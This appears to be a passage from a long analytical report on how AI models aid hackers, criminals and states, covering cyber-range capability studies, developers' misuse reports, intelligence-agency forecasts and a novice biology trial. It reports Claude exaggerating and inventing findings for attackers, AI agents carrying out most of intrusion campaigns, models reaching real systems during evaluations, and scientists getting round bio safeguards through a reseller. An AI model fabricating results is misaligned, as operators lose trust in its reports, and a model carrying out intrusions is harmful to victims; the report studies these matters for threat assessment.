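Attackers don't always need the strongest model. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes research from August by XBOW, which develops AI for security testing. XBOW found that mid-tier models could now mostly complete the moderately complex tasks they had struggled with six months earlier. GPT-5.5, by then no longer at the frontier, missed 10% of the flaws in one set of tests, while GPT-5 had missed 40%. XBOW's head of AI said the cheaper models can sometimes overtake a frontier model because users can afford to give them more time.

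Suppose a frontier model succeeds in 60% of runs and a mid-tier model in 15%, but the mid-tier model costs a tenth as much. For the price of one frontier run, an attacker can run the mid-tier model ten times, and the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. Hacking suits repeated attempts because a break-in either works or doesn't, so even a novice can usually tell when to stop. Someone growing a virus would have to spend days or weeks in a laboratory to find out whether each attempt had worked.

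The calculation assumes that each run has an independent chance of success. If the model lacks a necessary ability, it will fail in the same way every time. Students in the university contest who repeatedly asked for a complete solution to the same challenge succeeded only 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices, though they probably did this most with challenges that were too hard for them. Ten failed attempts on an undefended practice range use only computing time, but on a real network each of them could alert the defenders.

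The price differences can be bigger than in the example. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the costs of pairs of similar models on tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

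More money still helps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models' performance on two ranges rose log-linearly with the computing they used, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same improvement, so a group with $1 million gets three such improvements over someone with $1,000. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the thousandfold difference in their budgets. Coordinating agents may get more out of the same money. In an Anthropic experiment that CyberScoop also describes, a team of agents working separately found 21 flaws in a group of open-source projects, while a coordinated swarm found 266 using about four times as much computing.

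The cheaper models continue to improve. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this open-weight model, which anyone has been able to download since November, matched a leading closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither completed the hardest range, but real attackers may not need to be that capable. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that these attacks have relied on weaknesses that were already well known.

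## Records of misuse by hackers, criminals and states

Practice networks leave out much of what real attackers have to do. AI developers can observe some real attackers because they can see what customers ask their models to do. They ban the accounts they catch, and several developers publish reports about the misuse. These reports describe real crime and espionage, but the developers choose which cases to make public.

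### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Most of these reports describe a few memorable operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because the records had enough detail to show what each user had been doing. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

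The score adds three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and how much damage the user did or could have done. The risk formulas described earlier multiply their terms, so a zero in any term makes the result zero. That suits a forecast of harm, because an attack without a victim does no damage. But it would give a score of zero to a criminal who has built working malware and not yet used it. An inexperienced person who makes something dangerous by accident would also score zero, because that person has no harmful intent.

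If each part is scored from 0 to 10, an account that scores 0, 9 and 9 has the same total, 18, as one that scores 6, 6 and 6. Multiplying the scores would give 0 for the first and 216 for the second. Adding keeps accounts with a missing part visible, but the total is only a guide to which users deserve attention. A user with double the score of another isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Unless the two halves had very unequal numbers of accounts, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection might explain some of it. If investigators got better at finding serious attackers, the share would rise even if attackers as a whole had not changed.

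Models also improved during the year. Since the score counts the model's contribution, a user with the same skill and aims could score higher just by having a better model. That part of the rise would be real uplift, but the study can't separate it from the effect of better detection. It also can't show how many attackers there were, because it covers only a selection of accounts.

Most users wanted help preparing for an attack. About 69% used a model to develop malicious software or other capabilities, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used one to spread through a network after breaking in. Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though this may be partly because the scoring gives extra weight to spreading through a network. During the year, the researchers saw a modest shift towards using models inside networks after a break-in, including among people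 of low and moderate skill.

### A weak link with skill

Guru and colleagues also checked whether technically skilled users had higher scores. Because skill is one component of the score, they compared it with the rest of the score and found a weak correlation (*r* = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The number of different attack methods a user tried was about as weakly correlated (*r* = 0.27).

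Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation that each measure accounts for, about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of methods. If skill and the remaining score both followed a bell curve, the more skilled of two randomly chosen users would have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But with 832 accounts, a correlation of 0.28 is far too large to be due to chance, so skilled users did tend to score somewhat higher.

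The result undermines the common shortcut in threat analysis of treating the most skilled attackers as the most worrying. It is much weaker evidence that skill no longer matters, because the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack worked or how much the user gained from AI. Investigators also had to judge people's skill partly from their work with a model that writes expert code, so they may sometimes have mistaken the model's skill for the user's. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is.

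The choice of accounts could weaken it further. A beginner whose requests led to nothing would probably not attract much investigation or leave a detailed record, whereas a skilled user might be investigated and leave such a record even with modest aims. The beginners in the study would then be unusually successful, and comparing them with the skilled users would understate the value of skill.

Anthropic designed the score, chose the accounts, summarised what the users had done and assigned the numbers. It also anonymised the accounts, so outsiders can't rescore them. The telecoms company Verizon published some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis. Anthropic has reasons to want both high and low scores, since high scores make its investigators look useful but its products look dangerous. Outside analysts could check the trend if Anthropic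 let them score a random sample of accounts with the dates hidden.

### Five hacking operations

One group of attackers in the study reached the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 different methods, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because its system let AI agents link the steps of an attack and carry out most of them without help.

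Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state. The table compares this campaign with four operations from the company's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Operation | People | Organisations targeted | Known results |
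|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Not stated | About 30 | Access to a handful |
| Russian-aligned espionage | Not stated | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a government authority |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Several, working separately | Not stated | Data belonging to about 200 clients of one software provider; over a terabyte from another company |
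| Chinese group including two undergraduates | Several | About 50 | Student and citizen records; access to a retailer's systems |
| Hacktivist | One | 42 | Access to at least 14 |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign, while people picked the targets and approved the main decisions. In one phase, agents worked for one to four hours for every two to ten minutes of human attention. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, and the agents never have to wait for them, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations as they could without AI. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, so the operators had to check them.

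The Chinese group relied mostly on tools anyone can get, and Anthropic warned at the time that less experienced groups might be able to carry out similar attacks. By the following spring, a lone hacktivist was also using agents to run a campaign. Anthropic now says this use of agents has spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

The Russian-aligned operators spied mainly on Ukrainian and other European governments and on companies in the military drone business. According to Anthropic, their methods and targets fit the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. When people stepped in, it was mostly to refine the AI agents' instructions. Spies normally have to spend time and money replacing their software once security companies learn to recognise it, but here AI agents did most of that work, so getting caught set the operators back less.

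ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to a software provider's 200 clients. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that in attacks like these the operator often doesn't understand the victim's systems and leaves the details to the AI. This is some of the best evidence in the report that a model can replace knowledge an attacker used to need.

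The two undergraduates were studying computing at a university in the Chinese province of Hunan. One had interned at a security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive operations. Their group's AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one line of this work found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls the group's activity an espionage operation, and some of the material the group collected matched the interests of state intelligence, but Anthropic's report doesn't name a sponsor. It is hard to say whether such a group should be classed with the states or with the small teams.

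A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one victim, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a database of tens of millions of entries that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access to AI models. A larger budget is one of the main things that separates a criminal group from an individual on the RAND scale of operational capacity, but this person paid nothing for computing.

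### The view from Google and OpenAI

The September 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes a similar case. An attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used AI agents to steal login details, and planned, built and carried out the operation in less than six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker stole thousands of logins.

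The same report covers many state-linked groups, including Chinese and Iranian groups that use AI to research targets and write convincing messages, and a North Korean group that uses it to help steal cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarises the effect as greater speed and scale. But it attributes the six-hour theft to TeamPCP, a group that had been attacking widely used software projects since March and had written several malicious programs. SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated attacker. If SecurityWeek is right, an experienced team was behind the most striking case, although the article's headline refers to lesser-resourced attackers.

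Google's descriptions of the threat have changed quickly. In February 2026 it wrote of productivity gains, and in May it described AI use on an "industrial scale". By November, it was reporting that attackers increasingly used systems of several autonomous agents. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also announced that Google had, for the first time, found an attacker with a working zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

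These are changes in description, not in a measured rate. Google also has products to sell, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both introduces the November findings and promotes the company's AI security service. However, Google has some evidence of a kind that Anthropic mostly lacks. CyberInsider notes that the September edition draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Investigators who start with a victim can find an attack whichever model the attacker used, although victims who can afford such help are unlikely to be typical either.

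OpenAI's recent reports contain less about hacking. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two covert propaganda campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. Most of the cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) were also scams or influence operations. These cases can't show whether individuals have caught up with states at hacking, but they do show what AI adds for a state that already has staff and contacts.

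Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, the first at that level it had disrupted. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign material. Either AI contributed little to the campaign's reach, or the operators created the material with another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate Russian campaign that reached only small audiences.

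Propaganda cases reported by Anthropic suggest that states keep an advantage in reaching an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. AI also made writing easier for a Russian-directed operation in the Central African Republic, which reached far more people because it had a radio station that broadcast its material every day.

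### Has the gap between states and individuals closed?

Anthropic concludes that AI has "leveled the playing field" for criminals and states, and that intent now distinguishes them more than sophistication does. It adds that attribution is harder because an attack's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. The table gives these conclusions some support. The hacktivist attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14, while the Chinese state group attacked about 30 and got into only a handful.

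Those counts do not account for how hard the targets were to break into. A political party's website is usually easier to break into than a government ministry or a large technology company, and the hacktivist, unlike many spies, could move on whenever a victim was too difficult. The Chinese group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which a lone attacker can't do. The Russian total includes organisations that the operators had only scouted or planned to attack.

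Anthropic's choice of cases could make the gap in capability between individuals and state teams look closed even if it were still wide. The company says the cases are its most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". Suppose 1,000 individuals and 20 state teams use the same model, and 1% of the individuals and half of the state teams manage a large campaign. A report on large campaigns would then describe ten individuals and ten state teams. The two groups would look equally capable, even though a state team was 50 times as likely to succeed.

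States can also stay out of such reports more easily. A careful intelligence service can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer can see what it asks. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report was using a privately hosted model alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also found attackers using several companies' models, so each developer may see only part of an operation. The state operations that Anthropic caught may therefore be the less careful ones. If so, the reports make states look weaker than they are, and an individual who matched the operations that were caught would not necessarily match the best state teams.

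The cases are also partly out of date. In all but one, which involved the illicit copying of a model, people used Anthropic's less capable models rather than Mythos or Fable. Attackers might gain more from a stronger model, and the gains might go to different people.

Nobody observed any of these attackers working without AI. Anthropic says that the campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is plausible but is the investigators' estimate. Comparing a group before and after it adopted AI would help, and ShinyHunters had a long enough record of large thefts to make that possible, but its members, victims and methods would also have changed. Attackers who don't use AI may soon be too rare to serve as a comparison. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence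 group, who added that the attackers' operations had benefited.

Most of the "small" attackers were not beginners. At least one of the undergraduates had worked in the security industry, and the ShinyHunters affiliates were part of an established criminal business. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, but Claude helped develop the attack, so it is unclear how much of the skill was the hacktivist's own. Another attacker in the September report, a Russian speaker who targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, had a history of breaking into hotel booking and financial firms. These cases support the view that small applied teams gain a great deal. They show much less about novices, who might be more common among the 832 banned accounts than among the highlighted cases.

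Individuals seem to have gained mainly extra labour. Some can now attack dozens of organisations at once, which used to take a team, though this does not mean they can do whatever a state can do. People still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to make money from it. None of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

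By making labour cheaper, AI can still greatly increase the number of victims, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. Suppose a small company would pay a $5,000 ransom and an attack on it has a one in five chance of succeeding. The attacker can expect to earn $1,000, so an attack that costs $2,000 in working time isn't worth trying. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attacker can expect an $800 profit. Anthropic makes this argument in general terms, and it fits Irregular's warning that many firms have been safe only because skilled attackers had better uses for their time.

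### Weapons and biology

The September report describes almost nothing like a novice catching up with a state in physical work. In four of its cases, people used Claude to develop software for weapons, but Anthropic says they already had the hardware and knew how to use it. A group in northern Yemen used AI agents in place of software engineers on a guided rocket. They test-fired one, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong.

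The report also describes five biological cases. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. All five cases involved working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

The most worrying case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator was back within days and began sending some biology questions to another company's model. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit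 some of the resulting papers.

In another case, a scientist used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the scientist to its weakest ones, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The safeguards allowed this because the application was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, for state-supported programmes.

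An hour is very little time to write a grant application, and the speed is in line with what specialists said about Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. But writing an application is a small part of a research project, and these scientists already had colleagues, funding and in some cases high-security laboratories. Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists doing sensitive research want its models enough to get round its restrictions, not that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

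That conclusion depends partly on where Anthropic looked. In one search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like that will find professional scientists, not a novice working at home. Anthropic's biological safeguards were also designed mainly to keep information about known weapons from novices, so a novice who asked openly might leave only a few refused requests. The lack of novices among the five cases is therefore weak evidence of how many have tried. It is somewhat better evidence that none has made serious progress with Claude, since Anthropic would have had a strong reason to report such a case unless it thought publication was too dangerous.

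## What agencies and forecasters predicted, and what happened

AI developers see only what people do with their own models. Intelligence agencies can also watch attackers who avoid those models, and some agencies publish forecasts of which groups AI will help. The earliest of these forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Britain's ratings of January 2024

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the two years from January 2024. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant".

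| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deception and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Building attack tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
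| Spreading through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

NCSC rated the gains from using AI to research targets and deceive people highest for the least skilled attackers. But it thought highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced operations, such as generating malware that security filters would miss. These judgements are compatible because an attacker who gains a lot "from a low base" can still end up far behind an intelligence service.

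The ratings for attack tools are harder to reconcile with the rest of the assessment. NCSC wrote that any limited gain in developing malware would very probably go only to attackers who were already capable, but in its table the gain is moderate for novices and minimal for organised criminals. NCSC may have been counting simple tools that criminals would sell to novices, since it expected that market to grow.

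British intelligence analysts attach probabilities to their wording. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50% and "unlikely" 25 to 35%. The uplift ratings have no such definitions. We don't know how many more victims a criminal would have to deceive before "uplift" became "significant uplift", so we can check the direction of most ratings but not their size.

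### How the ratings held up

The forecast period ended in January 2026. NCSC had expected attackers to use AI mainly to improve their existing methods, and its 2025 annual review found that they were doing so, according to HSToday. This prediction was hard to get wrong, because almost any AI-assisted break-in can count as a faster version of an old method.

The prediction that the least skilled would become significantly better at deception is plausible, since a language model can write a convincing email without the spelling mistakes that used to give phishing away. But nobody seems to have measured the improvement. Records of misuse are a poor way to check the prediction, because a request for a phishing email can look like a request for an ordinary one.

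The NCSC expected AI to give little or no help with spreading through a network, and this was roughly right for most of the period. Few of the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse had used a model for this, and almost nobody in RAND's trial finished the harder exercises. By the spring of 2026, though, a commercial agent could solve all of those exercises.

NCSC's forecast about advanced uses was partly right. It thought these would very probably stay limited to attackers with money, good training data and expertise in both AI and hacking. A Chinese state group ran the first campaign Anthropic reported in which agents did most of the work. But the group used Claude, a commercial model, so it did not need a collection of malware to train its own. NCSC had treated training data as a major obstacle, and AI companies had removed much of that obstacle for anyone who could access their models.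 By the following spring, that included a lone hacktivist.

NCSC had assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. It gave artificial general intelligence as an example of transformative AI, but did not define a significant breakthrough. Steady progress was enough to make some ratings out of date. A very large change is possible without a breakthrough, since AISI's earlier and later estimates of the trend imply that the length of cyber tasks models can complete grows between eightfold and about 34-fold in two years.

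### The 2025 assessment

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, has no table of ratings but again puts states at the top. NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states with enough money, data and expertise would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals would sell AI tools as a service, which would help novices, who would again be starting with little capability.

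NCSC's best prediction was that AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws would very probably be the most important development. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, describes how quickly this has happened. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the widely used Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand in one month. By early November 2026, however, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

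AI tools also spread to less capable attackers, both through the criminal services that NCSC had emphasised and by other routes. In the autumn of 2026, attackers were using agent software that developers had written to help defenders test their own networks. Martin reports that they ran it on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools.

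We can't check whether highly capable states are still the only ones using AI's full potential, because NCSC did not say how to measure that potential and states hide their best tools. But public tests show that some commercial products now have very strong abilities. OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest practice network in autumn 2026.

NCSC also thought it unlikely (a 25 to 35% chance) that anyone would develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027. Agents have since attacked practice networks from start to finish without human help, but those networks had no active defenders. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents weaken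 the forecast without clearly refuting it. Even a fully automated attack on a well-defended target would not prove that NCSC had judged badly, because events with a 25 to 35% chance happen fairly often.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint statement. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agency heads predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and fundamentally change both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

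The statement says that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether novices or states gain more, because it does not rank them. Much of it is familiar security advice, which the agencies describe as newly urgent. Schneier on Security called it more measured than some of the headlines about it.

CyberScoop read the statement as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within the year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them. The official text is less specific. The forecast as CyberScoop read it has largely come true, because an open-weight model has since matched a leading closed one on some of AISI's practice networks.

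Three months after the statement, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that NCSC reported in late November is compatible with what experts had said about exploitation earlier that month. Attackers who would have broken in anyway may have switched to AI, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the total. Or the total may have risen before the experts could see it in their data. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without figures for both AI-assisted attacks and all attacks.

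NCSC said the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, which fits Irregular's finding that avoiding detection was one of GPT-6 Astra's weaker skills. The agencies were therefore right that AI would change attacks within months, at least in speed and cost. It is too early to say whether the change is fundamental.

### Forecasts to 2028

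NCSC made new predictions in its annual review of November 2026. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. NCSC also expects China, Russia and other states to use AI routinely in cyber operations by then. It considers China the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure, and The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) also reports that NCSC thinks China is probably the best equipped.

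These predictions concern attackers' capabilities more than their goals. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at greater scale.

ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the review also predicts attackers will use AI more to expand existing methods than to find new flaws. This prediction seems at odds with the 2025 assessment, which gave much weight to finding flaws. It also came a week after governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws, discovered with AI, in a programming language behind 70% of websites. But new flaws may matter less to attackers while old ones still work. In the year to August 2026, most successful attacks used known flaws, stolen logins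 or deception.

One forecast for 2028 already seems to be coming true. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the NCSC expected attackers to be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. By November, organisations in several sectors were reporting AI-assisted attacks on known flaws, though perhaps not yet on the scale the NCSC meant.

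On 1 December, four weeks after the annual review, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the post responds to two models solving AISI's hardest practice network, which NCSC calls "a significant step up in cyber capability". So far, NCSC has mostly been right about the direction of change, but some of it has happened sooner than NCSC expected. Its forecast that states will stay ahead could have the same weakness if abilities it attributes only to states reach other attackers sooner than it expects.

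NCSC's view of defenders also depends on the period. Dave Chismon, one of its senior technical officials, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The annual review says defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but only if they invest in using it. A large firm that can afford this investment may therefore benefit more than a small one.

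### Secret evidence

Intelligence agencies can draw on evidence that researchers couldn't collect in a trial. Like the earlier assessments, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. Intercepted messages or informants might reveal that a state has trained its own hacking model, or which power station it wants to attack. Researchers can't recruit a foreign intelligence service for a trial, and their volunteers presumably don't want to cause harm.

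Agencies also learn about attacks from victims and can help identify the attackers. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant. Britain and the European Union blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Attributing an attack to a particular service helps analysts judge that service's intent as well as its ability.

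Tech Monitor reports that Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 assessment, called it a declassified intelligence assessment. The published document gives conclusions without the secret evidence behind them, so readers can't tell whether NCSC put highly capable states first because it had seen their plans or because its analysts reasoned that money and data would matter. The secrecy is reasonable, because a state that learned how Britain was watching it could stop the surveillance.

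An official warning may also rest on evidence that is already public. CyberScoop notes that the Five Eyes statement does not specifically cite secret sources, and NCSC's December post responds to AISI's published test. Treating that post and the test as independent signs of danger counts much of the same evidence twice.

Agencies have reasons to err on the side of warning. If NCSC overstates a threat, companies may spend too much on security, but if it misses one, hospitals or power stations may suffer. A warning can also look mistaken afterwards because it prevented the attacks it predicted.

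Foreign governments and companies have their own reasons to dispute the warnings. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a software architect at a Chinese security company who dismisses the judgement about China as grandstanding and says Western countries have done the most to turn AI into a weapon. The NCSC's ranking does not address that claim, because the agency's task is to assess threats to Britain, not to compare China with Britain's allies. The public evidence is not enough to determine which country's agencies gain most.

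### Forecasts of the novice biology trial

Before the results of Hong's trial came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

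| | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts, median | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the result and the virologists' were furthest, with the biosecurity experts' in between, though the differences were not statistically significant. The virologists mainly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. Their medians with and without AI were 10 points apart, and the superforecasters' were 8 points apart, so the superforecasters were much better at judging how hard the work was but only slightly better at judging what AI would add.

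The trial was small, so chance accounts for some of the error. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, as the median respondent predicted, a group of 76 would still have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the error in the predictions for people with AI. Even if their true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

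Respondents to the survey also estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's result, 65 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

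Respondents also estimated outbreak risk under different possible results of a future trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI made no such difference. A fivefold gain for novices would therefore only slightly more than double the estimate. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

A simple model fits these answers fairly well. In it, 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices' success, and the other 0.1 rises in proportion to it. A fivefold increase in success gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that respondents gave. On this reading, they attributed about two-thirds of the risk to sources such as laboratory accidents, trained attackers and states. This inference is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's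 beliefs. Respondents may also have seen success by novices as a sign that the same models would help experts.

The trial made respondents more cautious about AI's future effects too. Their median forecast for a repeat with 2026 models was a 7% success rate in the AI group, rising to 11% by 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. Respondents may have adjusted too far after a single surprising result. Parry and colleagues note that AI has often improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer gave some of the bad advice that had held back novices in the first trial. In a repeat trial with 2026 models, around 16% of the AI group would have to succeed to match what the superforecasters had expected of the 2025 models.

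## Studies of workers, small companies and large firms

The largest controlled trials of misuse had about 150 participants each. Economists have compared thousands of employees doing ordinary work with and without AI, and some have run experiments on hundreds of companies. None of the workers or companies were attackers, but the economists were studying a similar question, whether AI helps people who are weak at a task more than people who are already good at it.

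### Where AI narrowed the gap

One of the best-known studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 customer support agents who got access to an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. An earlier version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) put the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

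*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, describes an early 2023 experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did two short writing tasks, and half of them could use ChatGPT for the second. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The correlation between people's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. The likely reason is that most people handed in ChatGPT's text with few or no changes, and their grades were no higher on average than those of its unedited answers.

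Both studies used models that are now long outdated, but a newer experiment also found a narrower gap. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants had to diagnose a problem at a fictional company and email their boss a solution. Some of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

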